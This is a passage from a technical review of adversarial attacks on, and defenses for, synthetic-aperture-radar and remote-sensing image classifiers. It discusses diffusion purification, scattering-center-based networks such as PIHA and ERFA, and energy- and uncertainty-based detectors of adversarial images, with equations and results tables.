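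UAD-RS recovers much of the lost accuracy, but the results remain 16 to 62 points below clean accuracy. PSGAN did better than UAD-RS with this classifier on AID under five of the seven attacks, in one case by 14 points. UAD-RS did better in most other combinations of classifier and attack. In segmentation, the gains were smaller because the attacks did less damage. On Vaihingen, for example, C&W reduced the pixel accuracy of the PSPNet network from 83.6% to 59.2%, and purification raised it to 77.8%.

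All of these attacks targeted a classifier without its purifier. Yu and colleagues also report accuracy after purification only for attacked images, so the effect of purification on accuracy for clean images is unclear.

The purifier's performance also depends on its training data. When Yu and colleagues purified AID images with the diffusion model trained on UCM, ResNet18's accuracy under the IFGSM attack fell from 56.4% to 37.4%. They also suspect that extremely bright pixels, such as those in the Zurich images, lead to uneven denoising.

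### Cleaning the features as well

Part of a perturbation may survive purification and grow as it passes through the classifier's layers. *Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) adds a second stage to address this.

The first stage is a diffusion purifier that also filters the image by spatial frequency. It weakens the high-frequency content, where perturbations tend to dominate, and tries to preserve edges and other structures. The second stage uses a statistical model of how the classifier's early feature channels normally behave. If an image produces unusual values, this stage switches off some channels at random, with a higher probability for channels that are more vulnerable to attack.

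The study reports consistent gains in robustness on UCM and AID across several networks and attacks. Both data sets are optical, so these results are not evidence that the method works on radar either. The second stage also needs access to the classifier's internals, whereas an ordinary purifier needs only the classifier's input.

### What tests on radar images have measured

There is little direct evidence for SAR. In their review *Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning*, Arun, Soni and Raj (2026) state that no large-scale benchmarks exist for diffusion defenses in SAR target recognition. They report 67.3% accuracy for DiffPure under PGD on synthetic SAR images, but neither of the two works they cite for this figure contains a radar experiment.

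The closest test on real SAR images is by Brignac and colleagues, whose generative model redraws the target from other viewing angles. DiffPure starts the reverse process from a noisy copy of the attacked image, so t* determines how much of that image survives. The model of Brignac and colleagues instead starts from pure noise. A separate network first uses the known viewing angles to convert the attacked image into a three-dimensional block of features. The program then renders these features from a new angle to guide the diffusion model as it draws that view. The perturbation can therefore affect the result only through the features.

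Brignac and colleagues also tested randomized smoothing, a defense that uses noise without a generative model. The classifier labels 100 noisy copies of the image and outputs the majority label. The table gives percent accuracy on MSTAR. The noise levels of 0.002 and 0.01 correspond to about 0.5 and 2.6 gray levels.

| Attack | No defense | Noise 0.002 | Noise 0.01 | One new view | Ten new views |
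|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 99.5 | 28.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| PGD, budget 0.001 | 44.0 | 59.6 | 24.1 | 82.9 | 95.5 |
| PGD, budget 0.005 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.9 | 82.4 | 94.2 |
| One on-target scatterer | 59.2 | 62.9 | 14.2 | 82.5 | 90.9 |
| Three on-target scatterers | 30.5 | 27.6 | 7.1 | 75.3 | 85.6 |

Plain noise failed at both levels, because the weaker noise left the stronger PGD perturbation fully effective and the stronger noise ruined the classifier's accuracy even on clean images. *SRAW-Attack* also found little benefit from randomized smoothing on MSTAR, where it lowered PGD's fooling rate against a ResNet only from 79.1% to 77.0%. Any benefit of diffusion purification for SAR would therefore have to come from the diffusion model's redrawing of the image.

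Using a single redrawn view lowers clean accuracy by about five points, but voting among ten views more than recovers the loss. Voting also adds about ten points to accuracy under three scatterers. Each extra view requires another full run of the generative model, so the defense is much slower than smoothing with the same number of votes.

The reported percentages do not quite fit the test set of 500 images that Brignac and colleagues describe. The defended classifier's percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 550. The undefended classifier's percentages under attack fit a total of 495, probably the images it had labeled correctly before the attack. Out of all 550 images, its accuracy under three scatterers would be 27.5% instead of 30.5%, a small difference compared with the gain from the defense.

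A more serious limitation is that the attacks targeted only the classifier. Brignac and colleagues leave attacks on the complete system, including the generative model, to future work.

### What speckle and small targets probably change

No published test seems to apply DiffPure's procedure itself to MSTAR, so its behavior there is a matter of inference.

A purifier can safely remove grain from a photograph, where it is a defect, but speckle is part of a clean SAR image. A diffusion model trained on SAR images learns to generate speckle, and this training does little to make it remove a perturbation that looks like speckle. However, the model would probably replace the original speckle with new speckle of the same kind, which should disrupt a perturbation tuned pixel by pixel. A defender could also train the model on despeckled images, but the classifier would then have to learn to work with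 smooth images too.

The added noise also fits radar images poorly because it is equally strong everywhere, whereas speckle scales with brightness. In the earlier filter example, the ground has an average amplitude of 14 gray levels, so its speckle has a standard deviation of about 7 levels, roughly the strength of the purifier's noise after 10 steps. At 120 steps, the noise is seven times as strong as the speckle, and the model has to replace most of the ground and the shadow with generated content, though the brightest echoes from the vehicle still stand out. Adding the noise to the logarithm of the image would treat dark and bright areas more evenly.

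The background a generative model invents matters because MSTAR classifiers rely too heavily on background. If the model produces generic ground, it removes cues the classifier uses, and clean accuracy may fall. If the model has learned which ground goes with which vehicle, it may restore those cues and make the defense look more effective than it would be at a new site.

The small size of the targets adds to the problem. A T-72's hull covers roughly 600 of the 7,744 pixels in an MSTAR crop, or about 8%. A diffusion model's training loss usually weights every pixel equally, so most of it comes from the ground. The model could therefore have a low average error and still reproduce hatches and wheels badly. Adding extra noise to the regions the classifier relies on, as *Divide and Conquer* does, could erase the few echoes that distinguish two similar vehicles.

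Scarce training data may not be a major obstacle, since UAD-RS achieved useful results on UCM, which has fewer images than MSTAR's common training set. However, a diffusion model trained on so few images may partly memorize them. This could help on MSTAR, because the test images show the same vehicles from nearly the same angles as the training images. It would hurt when a vehicle carries different equipment, because the model might redraw it to match one from the training set.

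The work above concerns amplitude images. In *Plural Adversarial Sample Generation Method for SAR-ATR System*, Zhang and Xiong (2024) extended attacks to networks that process complex-valued SAR data and reported an 87.8% success rate for untargeted attacks. A purifier for such a network would have to model phase as well as amplitude.

### Reflectors that look like clean data

An added reflector is the hardest perturbation for a purifier to remove. Peng and colleagues' scatterers change pixels by 90 gray levels, which is too much for noise of 52 levels to hide, especially when the affected pixels are clustered. The noise would need about 200 steps to reach 90 levels in each pixel, and noise that strong also damages the vehicle's own scattering centers, many of which are no brighter than the reflector. A single noise level therefore probably cannot both remove the reflector and preserve the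 vehicle.

The reverse process might still remove a reflector that appears where no training vehicle has a strong echo, but it is less likely to remove one that resembles an ordinary corner on the hull.

The measurements by Brignac and colleagues partly agree with this. With ten views, the strongest PGD attack lowered accuracy by less than one point compared with clean images, while three added scatterers lowered it by nine. The defense still classified 85.6% of the images with added scatterers correctly, so redrawing the whole target evidently removes or weakens many added echoes. Starting from pure noise may help, because the model does not have to keep any bright pixel of the input.

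A purifier that removes unfamiliar echoes may also remove real ones. Crews attach fuel drums, stowage boxes and extra armor to their vehicles, and these can produce strong echoes that are missing from the training images. Clean accuracy on MSTAR's common split would hardly reveal this problem, because the split tests on the same vehicles used in training.

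## Classifiers built on scattering-center features

A physics-informed classifier bases its prediction partly on the target's scattering centers, whose positions depend on the vehicle's metal structure. It takes the image as it is, whereas a purifier changes the image and leaves the classifier unchanged. The argument for using such a classifier as a defense is plausible for small pixel changes but much weaker for added reflectors. There is little direct evidence, since only SGCIF-VAE, of the three designs covered in most detail here (SGCIF-VAE, PIHA and ERFA), has reported results under adversarial perturbations.

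### Why strong echoes should be hard to disturb

The corner where a tank's turret meets its hull returns a strong echo from the same place in every image taken from a similar angle. An attacker who changes each pixel by a few gray levels cannot move that echo. *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition*, which introduces SGCIF-VAE, argues on this basis that topological features (the relative positions of the strong echoes) are more stable under adversarial perturbations than visual features. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Physics Inspired Hybrid Attention for SAR Target Recognition*, also call physical features robust, but add that these features may not suit the task at hand.

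The argument is partly right, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a scattering center covers a 3×3 block of pixels, each with a gray level of 200, and the program estimates its amplitude as their average. An attack with a budget of 4/255 can change that estimate by at most 4 levels, or 2%. In a network that takes 20 such amplitudes as input, only 20 of these changes can add up, whereas thousands of tiny pixel changes added up to the large shift in the earlier linear classifier's score.

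Faint centers are less secure because extraction methods discard everything below a threshold. With a threshold of 13 gray levels, the same attack can add a center to the extracted list by raising it from 11 levels to 15, or delete one by lowering it from 15 to 11. If two similar vehicles differ mainly in their faint echoes, the attacker needs to change only those echoes.

A target's strong scattering centers also appear and disappear as the viewing angle changes, even when its geometry is fixed. A dihedral one meter long, for example, loses its response when the radar's direction changes by about one degree.

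### Extracting scattering centers from an image

Extraction reverses the simulation that attackers use to add a reflector. The attributed scattering center model gives the echo for any set of parameters, and the program looks for a few sets whose echoes add up to the measured signal. Huang and colleagues do this with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), as do Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting SAR ATR Trustworthiness via ERFA*, who state the problem as

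min ‖z‖₀ subject to ‖s − D z‖₂ ≤ ε

Here s is the radar signal, which the program recovers from the complex image with a Fourier transform. Each column of the dictionary D is the computed echo of one possible scattering center, and z holds the strengths of these centers. ‖z‖₀ counts the centers with nonzero strength, and ε is now the level of noise and clutter, not a perturbation budget. Trying every combination of centers would take too long, so OMP adds one center at a time.

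1. It compares the signal with every column of the dictionary and picks the best match.
2. It recomputes the strengths of all the centers picked so far, so that together they fit the signal as closely as possible.
3. It subtracts their combined echo and searches the remainder for the next center.
4. It stops when another center would add almost nothing to the energy of the reconstruction.

Gao, Li and colleagues search for positions first, then for the length and orientation at each one. They leave out the parameters for frequency and aspect dependence, α and γ, because these have little effect over a narrow band and a small range of angles. MSTAR's frequencies lie within about 3% of 9.6 GHz, so at equal strength the echoes of a trihedral (α = 1) and a sphere (α = 0) differ by at most 3% in amplitude. Extraction can therefore hardly distinguish between kinds of point reflector, though it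 can separate long reflectors from points.

The program then turns the centers back into an image and sets every pixel below 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) to zero, which removes most of the background clutter.

Extracting these features is slow. Ordinary OMP took 55 seconds and 4 GB of memory per MSTAR image on a desktop computer. Gao, Li and colleagues reduced this to 14 seconds and 1 GB by cropping a 5×5-pixel block around each position and reusing one small dictionary for all the blocks. By comparison, the compressed networks of Wickramasinghe and colleagues classified an MSTAR image in less than half a millisecond.

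### From a list of centers to a network

The simplest way to use the extracted centers is to turn them into a list of features and append it to the features that the network computes from the image, but this can reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues rebuilt one such method, FEC, and trained it on 30% of the usual training images. It scored 68.4% on ordinary test images, while A-ConvNet, which uses no physical information, scored 87.7%. Two other fusion methods did much better than FEC with the same extracted parameters, so accuracy depends heavily on how a network uses the centers.

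A graph preserves more of the structure. Each center becomes a node that carries its parameters, and the edges describe how the centers relate. Three designs use such graphs for purposes other than defense. *Multi-Level Heterogeneous Knowledge Transfer Network on Forward Scattering Center Model* (2025) combines the graph with features from A-ConvNet to compensate for scarce training data. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) uses a graph to handle wrong training labels. *SAR-GTR* (2025) feeds the scattering parameters and the target's topology into a graph transformer, a network that weighs the relations between nodes, and tests it on ATRNet-STAR, a newer vehicle data set.

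Using a graph does not by itself protect a classifier. Zhang, Wijeratne and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Network for Accurate and Low-complexity SAR ATR*, built a graph from the SAR image itself to reduce computation. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial attack on GNN-based SAR image classifier*, then ran FGSM on a graph network with 99.1% accuracy on MSTAR. Changing each pixel by less than 3/255 reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. Because that network works from pixels, the result is not evidence against graphs of scattering centers, but it does show that any robustness they have would have to come from extracting the scattering centers rather than from the graph form.

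The physical information can also guide the network's attention, as in PIHA, or constrain its training, as in ERFA. SGCIF-VAE uses it to guide image reconstruction.

### SGCIF-VAE: rebuilding the target from its strong points

SGCIF-VAE is a variational autoencoder, so it computes a distribution for each image and draws the image's code from it at random. An ordinary autoencoder may keep part of the perturbation in its code and reproduce it in the rebuilt image. SGCIF-VAE addresses this problem in several ways.

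One classifier uses the target's strong scattering points to guide the extraction of topological features, which it combines with ordinary image features. If a perturbation shifts the network's attention to a patch of grass, the strong points should shift it back to the vehicle. A weighting step then restores some of the spatial structure in the rebuilt image.

A special loss function separates class-relevant from class-irrelevant information during training. In a T-72 image, the arrangement of echoes from the hull and turret should count as relevant, and the texture of the grass as irrelevant. SGCIF-VAE supports this separation with a two-way version of the information bottleneck. In its basic form, which *Multi-Level Heterogeneous Knowledge Transfer Network on Forward Scattering Center Model* also uses, the bottleneck looks for features Z that keep information about the class Y and discard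 the rest of the image X:

max I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z)

I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another, and β sets how strongly the training compresses. Naming one of ten equally likely classes takes only 3.3 bits, while an 88×88 image would hold 7,744 bits even if every pixel were either black or white. The classifier could therefore, in principle, discard nearly everything in the image, which might also remove a perturbation spread over the faint pixels.

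The weakness of this idea is that an adversarial perturbation is relevant to the network's decision, because it works by serving as evidence for a class. A bottleneck trained on clean images removes the perturbation only if training has also made the network insensitive to it.

SGCIF-VAE achieved over 90% accuracy on MSTAR against weak perturbations and over 60% against stronger ones, but the paper's abstract does not name the attacks or budgets, which are essential for interpreting these results. The adversarially trained networks of Chen, Zhang and colleagues scored between 71% and 86% under white-box PGD at 1/255, so a score over 90% under the same test would be a clear advance. The result would be much less impressive if the attack targeted only the classifier and left out the autoencoder, since a plain median filter reduced PGD's average fooling rate to 7.6% in such a test. The designers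 promised to release their code, which would let others attack the complete system.

### PIHA and the once-for-all tests

Huang and colleagues' physics-inspired hybrid attention (PIHA) uses the scattering parameters to select which of the network's features to strengthen, rather than passing the parameters directly to the classifier.

1. OMP extracts the scattering centers. A clustering algorithm, K-means, sorts them into groups with similar parameters, and the program turns each group back into an image of one component of the target. The main experiments use four components.
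2. The network divides its channels into the same number of groups. It converts each component image into a map and multiplies one group of channels by it, which strengthens the features located on that component.
3. It averages each channel, counting only the positions where the response exceeds a threshold. An average over the whole image would mostly measure background.
4. It computes a weight for each channel from these averages. Corresponding channels in the four groups compete, because their weights must add up to 1.
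5. It adds the result to the output of an ordinary attention block, which computes its weights from the image features alone.

The last step is a safeguard that should let the ordinary attention dominate when the physical information is poor. When Huang and colleagues removed the ordinary attention block from DenseNet-121, a deep network for photographs, accuracy fell to 78.9%, below the 95.4% the network reached without any attention.

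Because many networks reach about 99% on the usual MSTAR split, Huang and colleagues also devised a harder test, the once-for-all (OFA) protocol. They train a network once on images taken at a depression angle of 17° (the angle of the radar's view below the horizontal), then test it on three sets without retraining. OFA-1 is the common test set at 15°. OFA-2 adds two more BMP-2s and two more T-72s. OFA-3 contains three vehicle classes at 15°, 30° and 45°. They also vary the share of the training images used, from 90% down to 10%.

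The table gives accuracy in percent for DenseNet-121 trained on 90% of the images. The rows differ in the information the program uses to divide the target into components.

| Basis of the components | OFA-1 | OFA-2 | OFA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no PIHA) | 95.4 | 91.7 | 60.4 |
| Pixel brightness, without the scattering model | 96.5 | 92.8 | 63.1 |
| Positions of the scattering centers | 96.7 | 93.4 | 62.9 |
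| Six scattering parameters | 97.4 | 94.4 | 62.1 |

Brightness alone gives about half of the improvement on OFA-1, and on OFA-3 it does slightly better than the full set of parameters. Repeated runs on OFA-3 varied by two or three points, so the difference there may be due to chance. Much of PIHA's benefit may come from showing the network where the bright parts of the target are, which requires no electromagnetic theory. This matters for defense because an attacker can change brightness much more easily than the shape of a hull.

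PIHA's largest gain on OFA-1 with this much training data is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues report that it raised A-ConvNet's accuracy from 87.0% to 95.0%. Gao, Li and colleagues ran the same test with a plain A-ConvNet and measured 96.7%. Input size may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues used 128×128-pixel images, which show more ground around the vehicle, while Gao, Li and colleagues used 88×88.

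Huang and colleagues tested PIHA on new vehicles, new angles and small training sets, but not under any adversarial attack.

### ERFA: matching the image to its reconstruction

Electromagnetic reconstruction feature alignment (ERFA), the method of Gao, Li and colleagues, applies the physics mainly through the training loss. A single network processes both the amplitude image and the reconstruction that OMP produces from the scattering centers. The network consists of the first layers of VGG16, already trained on photographs, and a small convolutional classifier. The loss is

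L = ½ (L_image + L_reconstruction) + L_align

The first two terms are the cross-entropy losses for the two inputs. L_align is small when the network's output for an image is closer to the output for its own reconstruction than to the outputs for the other reconstructions in the batch, and vice versa. The reconstruction contains little clutter, so the network can match the two outputs only by ignoring most of the clutter in the image.

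A batch holds 32 images from ten classes, so some of those other reconstructions show the same type of vehicle. If training enforces the match too strictly, it pushes images of the same class apart. FACTUAL avoids this by grouping all images of a class, while ERFA has the network learn how strictly to enforce the match.

Gao, Li and colleagues also used several attribution methods to find the image regions each network based its decisions on, and calculated how much of these regions lay on the target, in the shadow and in the background. The table compares four networks on MSTAR, with all figures in percent. IRSC-RVGGNet appends features of individual scattering centers to the image features. MS-PIHA uses PIHA in a network that processes the image at several scales. In the test at a new site, the networks trained on vehicles on one stretch of grassland and classified vehicles on another.

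| Network | Use of scattering centers | Background share | Usual test | 30° depression angle | New site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | None | 42 | 99.0 | 90.0 | 67.8 |
| IRSC-RVGGNet | Extra features | 39 | 99.5 | 86.3 | 81.8 |
| MS-PIHA | Attention | 28 | 99.4 | 92.3 | 91.9 |
| ERFA | Training constraint | 11 | 99.7 | 97.1 | 95.3 |

A-ConvNet loses almost a third of its accuracy at a new site, while ERFA loses less than five percentage points. Appending the physical features does little to stop a network from relying on the ground. Gao, Li and colleagues suggest that IRSC-RVGGNet loses some position information because it processes each scattering center as a separate patch.

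Part of ERFA's lead comes from the pretrained network. Without the alignment, that network already reached 99.2% accuracy on the usual split, but 42% of its decision basis was in the background. Adding the alignment raised accuracy by less than half a point but reduced the background share to 11%. Accuracy on this split therefore barely indicates whether a classifier recognizes the vehicle or its surroundings.

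The improvement is smaller on harder tasks. ERFA reached 77.5% on OFA-3, compared with 72.3% for MS-PIHA and 69.6% for A-ConvNet. On three types of ship from OpenSARShip, it scored 85.7%, compared with 81.0% for A-ConvNet, but 32% of its decision basis still lay in the background. As with PIHA, none of the tests used an adversarial attack.

### Changed conditions are not attacks

The PIHA and ERFA studies describe their networks as robust, meaning that they stay accurate when the angle, vehicle or ground changes. These changes can be large, but they aren't chosen to exploit the network's errors. Testing under changed conditions measures the average loss over new images, whereas an attacker searches for the highest loss within a perturbation budget around each image. In the earlier linear example, a chosen perturbation shifted the score by 1.2, 88 times as much as random noise of the same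 size.

A classifier can tolerate a change in viewing angle that alters the whole image and still fail under small adversarial changes. A-ConvNet kept 90.0% accuracy at a depression angle of 30°, but in experiments by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, an ordinarily trained A-ConvNet fell to 26.3% accuracy when PGD changed each pixel by at most one gray level.

Reduced reliance on the background might still help somewhat against pixel perturbations. In the linear example, all 7,744 pixels affected the score. If only the 600 or so pixels on a T-72's hull counted, with the same average weight of 0.01, a perturbation of 4/255 could shift the score by just 0.09. However, a classifier that has to separate the classes with fewer pixels will probably give each pixel more weight, so the real benefit would be smaller. ERFA is well suited to measuring this benefit because the same network can be trained with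 and without the alignment.

Training a network with ERFA to concentrate on the vehicle could make it more vulnerable to reflectors placed there. According to *SRAW-Attack*, classifiers rely excessively on the background because the information in SAR images is sparse. Reflectors on the vehicle leave most of the background unchanged, so such a classifier may still give the right answer. A network trained with ERFA uses the background less and relies most on the region the attacker changes.

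### An added reflector becomes a feature

An attacker with a few reflectors can create scattering centers, although the argument from geometry assumes that attackers can neither create nor move them. Peng and colleagues compute their adversarial scatterers with the same formula that fills the OMP dictionary, so extraction can represent such a scatterer almost perfectly. Their search allows the scatterer to be as bright as the strongest part of the target, so OMP may pick it before most of the vehicle's own centers. A median filter would at least remove some of the reflection, whereas extraction turns it into a clean feature with a position, a length and an orientation.

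Added reflectors can change a graph substantially. A vehicle with 20 scattering centers has 190 pairs. Three added reflectors raise the number to 253, so about a quarter of the pairs include a false center. In PIHA, a reflector with unusual parameters could take up one of the four components and force the vehicle's real centers into the other three. In ERFA, the reflector would appear in both the reconstruction and the image, so the alignment would not train the network to ignore it.

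These are predictions, because researchers seem to have tested the published scatterer attacks only on networks that take the image itself as input. Peng and colleagues attacked eight such networks. Ye and colleagues used on-target scatterers to attack eight convolutional networks and one graph network built on the image.

Attackers can also use the physical models. The 2023 review by Gao and colleagues lists one attack that extracts a target's scattering centers and then deforms the image, and a black-box attack that uses an improved version of OMP. An attacker who can edit the image file can change the centers' positions as well as their brightness. The smooth warp in *SRAW-Attack* also moves echoes relative to each other, which changes the relations that topological features describe.

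An attacker can use an interpretable network to decide where to place a reflector. In *Physics-Oriented Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Target Recognition*, Cui used SAR-BagNet to find the regions that most influence a classifier's decision and chose the position and size of the scatterers accordingly. The attack reduced accuracy on simulated images from 100% to 14.4%. Li, Hu and colleagues had built their defense on the same type of network because its decisions are easy to trace.

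PIHA's ordinary attention block can take over when the physical information is of little use, which should limit the damage from a failed extraction. It is less likely to help against a reflector, because the physical information is then clear but misleading, and the ordinary block uses features from the same altered image.

Another defense is to look for signs that the classifier is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) uses a Bayesian network, which estimates the uncertainty of its output, and flags over 80% of images with adversarial scatterers at a false alarm rate below 20%. Its visual explanations locate up to 90% of the scatterers. An operator could then disregard those echoes, though the method does not do so automatically.

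A defender could also train a physics-informed classifier on simulated scatterers, as Peng and colleagues did with A-ConvNet. For PIHA, the obstacle is computing time. Each extraction takes 14 seconds, so a 20-iteration search with a new extraction at every iteration would take nearly five minutes per image. One pass through MSTAR's 2,747 training images would then take about nine days on one computer. ERFA needs a new reconstruction only for the final attacked image, so a pass would take about 11 hours.

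### When extraction hides the gradient

Even a pixel attack can give a misleading result if the classifier includes an extraction step. PGD relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, but extraction steps change their output in jumps: OMP picks one center over another, K-means assigns each center to one group, and the threshold sets faint pixels to zero. With a threshold of 0.05, or about 13 gray levels, a reconstructed pixel at 10 levels becomes 0. Raising it to 11 still gives 0, so the gradient at that point is zero. Raising it to 14, which a budget of 4/255 allows, would make it appear at full strength, but this gradient masking keeps PGD from finding such changes.

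Testers can easily inflate the result further. To save time, they might extract the components once from the clean image and reuse them throughout the attack, so half of PIHA's attention would use information that the attack never changed. A similar problem arises if the attack changes only the amplitude image while OMP still runs on the original complex data. An intruder in the processing chain could alter both the image and the complex data, and a reflector on the vehicle always alters both.

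A proper test has to repeat the extraction for every altered image, and either replace the jumps with a smooth approximation when computing gradients or use an attack that needs no gradients. At 14 seconds per extraction, a 20-step attack on all 2,425 test images would take about eight days on one computer. The full scatterer search of Peng and colleagues tries up to 9,000 altered versions of an image, which would take up to 35 hours per image. These long running times may be one reason nobody seems to have published such a test for PIHA.

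ERFA should be much easier to test. The alignment acts only during training, and the finished network can classify an amplitude image without a reconstruction. Used this way, it is an ordinary convolutional network with ordinary gradients, and PGD would need at most seconds per image.

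## Detectors that flag adversarial images

A detector computes a score from the image, or from the classifier's response to it, and flags the image when the score suggests manipulation. Detecting an attack should be easier than classifying the attacked image correctly. The 2023 review by Gao and colleagues lists three detectors for SAR images, all from the same research group as the review and all tested only on pixel perturbations. Later work also covers reflectors and ship images.

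### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Let M(x) be the detector's score for an image x. The detector flags x if M(x) reaches a threshold θ. Two rates describe how well this works:

true positive rate (TPR) = flagged attacked images / all attacked images

false positive rate (FPR) = flagged clean images / all clean images

Raising the threshold θ lowers both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR), so one pair of rates describes the detector at only one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one.

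Suppose four clean images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four attacked images score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.35 catches all four attacks but raises one false alarm, so the TPR is 1 and the FPR is 0.25. A threshold of 0.65 raises no false alarms but misses two attacks. The attacked image has the higher score in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but an operator uses a single threshold, usually one with few false alarms, and two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at a low false-alarm rate.

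### The energy of the classifier's outputs

For each class i, a classifier computes a raw output fᵢ(x), and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

A detector could simply flag images with a low top probability, but many attacks push the probability of the wrong class close to 100%. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images*, therefore try to estimate p(x), which measures how well an image fits the training data as a whole. They reinterpret the classifier as a model of images and classes together, with p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z, where Z is a constant. Adding this up over all classes gives p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with the energy

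E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

An image that fits the training data should have low energy, and an adversarial example should have higher energy.

The energy retains information that the softmax function discards. Suppose a ten-class network gives a clean image an output of 12 for one class and 2 for each of the others, and gives an attacked image 7 for one class and −3 for each of the others. The differences between outputs are the same, so the confidence is 99.96% for both images. The energies are −12 and −7, so a threshold between them separates the two images.

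Ordinary training does not turn this p(x) into a true probability estimate. Adding the same number to all the outputs for an image leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged, so the loss does not directly control the energy. Zhang, Gao and colleagues observed the energy gap between clean and attacked images in trained networks, but it does not follow from the formula. Normalizing flows are trained to estimate p(x) directly, yet Arun and colleagues note that even they sometimes assign a high probability to unfamiliar or adversarial images.

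The basic energy detector uses an existing classifier without changing it and only needs a threshold. Zhang, Gao and colleagues set the threshold on a fifth of the test images so that 95% of clean images pass, which means an FPR of 5%. (They count clean images as the positives, so their tables give this setting as a 95% true positive rate.)

A second version widens the gap by fine-tuning the classifier with an extra loss:

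L = L_class + λ · [ max(0, E(x_clean) − E_low) + max(0, E_high − E(x_adv)) ]

L_class is the cross-entropy loss on clean images, and λ is 0.1. E_low and E_high are the average energies of clean and attacked images, respectively, before fine-tuning. If they are −12 and −7, a clean image with an energy of −10 adds 2 to the bracket, while one at −13 adds nothing. An attacked image adds to the bracket only if its energy is below −7. This kind of penalty is called a hinge loss because it is zero on one side of a bound and rises steadily on the other. Accuracy on clean images stayed stable for every λ between 0 and 1.

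Like adversarial training, the fine-tuned version of the detector needs adversarial examples. Zhang, Gao and colleagues left out attacks that succeeded less than 10% of the time because these gave them too few images for fine-tuning. This suggests that they tuned the detector separately for each attack they tested it on, an advantage that a defender facing an unknown attack would not have.

### Perturbations confined to the target

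Two well-known detectors look at the features inside the network instead of its outputs. Both were designed for photographs. The first estimates local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), roughly the number of directions in which the training data spread out around an image. It finds the k nearest training images in a random sample, measured by their features, and computes

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

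where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest. If the average logarithm is −0.5, the LID is 2, and if it is −0.05, the LID is 20. A high value means that nearly all the neighbors are about equally far away, as in a space with many dimensions, and the detector treats this as a sign of an attack.

The other uses the Mahalanobis distance:

M(x) = (v − μ) Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)ᵀ

Here v is the image's feature vector, μ is the average vector of the class the network predicted, and Σ is now the covariance matrix of the features. A deviation counts more in directions where clean images vary little.

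Most tests let the attack change every pixel. Zhang, Gao and colleagues also confined perturbations to a 64×64-pixel box around the vehicle, to the vehicle and its shadow, or to the vehicle alone. The LID and Mahalanobis detectors got clearly worse as the region shrank, and their AUC fell by nearly 20% in the worst case.

The size of the region explains much of this. Changing all 16,384 pixels of a full MSTAR image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.0. Changing only the roughly 600 pixels on a T-72's hull by the same amount gives a length of 0.77. Features computed from the ground and the shadow then stay almost normal, so the image remains close to clean images in feature space. An attack must still change the network's outputs to succeed, however small the region is, which is probably why detectors that use the outputs lost less as the region shrank.

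The experiments used MSTAR and three networks (ResNet34, VGG16 and DenseNet121). The attacks were FGSM and BIM with a budget of 8/255, plus DeepFool and C&W. Only attacked images that fooled the classifier counted. The test sets also contained images with random noise as strong as the perturbations, so a detector could not succeed just by finding noise.

The basic energy detector beat softmax confidence thresholding by about 10% on average, both in AUC and in the share of attacks detected at a 5% false positive rate. The fine-tuned version outperformed the LID and Mahalanobis detectors in most cases. Its lead was largest for perturbations confined to the vehicle or to the vehicle and its shadow, but it performed only about as well as both detectors when the whole image was perturbed.

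The energy detectors did poorly against BIM unless the perturbation was confined to the vehicle or to the vehicle and its shadow. This is a serious gap because BIM is almost the same attack as PGD, the standard test. Zhang, Gao and colleagues suggest that repeated updates bring the image closer to the training data. A more specific reason may lie in the energy formula, in which a high output for any class lowers the energy. An attack that takes many steps can raise the output for the wrong class to a very high value, but an attack confined to the vehicle cannot raise it as much.

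Detection was also weaker on VGG16, and on ResNet34 it got worse as perturbations became smaller. Few attacks restricted to the vehicle succeeded often enough to be included, so the results for them rest on few cases. Even these perturbations do not correspond to a physical reflector, because the attack sets the change in each pixel separately and follows no scattering model.

### Disagreement among sampled networks

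*Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, from the group behind the on-target scatterer attack, tests detection against reflectors directly. Its Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. To classify an image, the program draws a complete set of weights at random, runs the network, and repeats this T times. Each run t gives a list of class probabilities pₜ, and the average of these lists is the prediction. The uncertainty score is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights:

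I = H( (1/T) Σₜ pₜ ) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

H is the entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The first term measures the total uncertainty of the average prediction, and the second measures how uncertain the individual runs are.

Consider an example with two classes and two runs. If both runs give 50% to each class, both terms equal 1 bit and I is 0. The image is ambiguous, but the sampled networks give the same output. If one run gives 99% to the T-72 and the other gives 99% to the T-62, the average is still 50% for each, so the first term is still 1 bit. The second is only 0.08, so I is 0.92. Sampled networks should agree on images like those in the training data, because that data constrained all of them in the same way. They may disagree on images unlike the training data, which attacks tend to produce.

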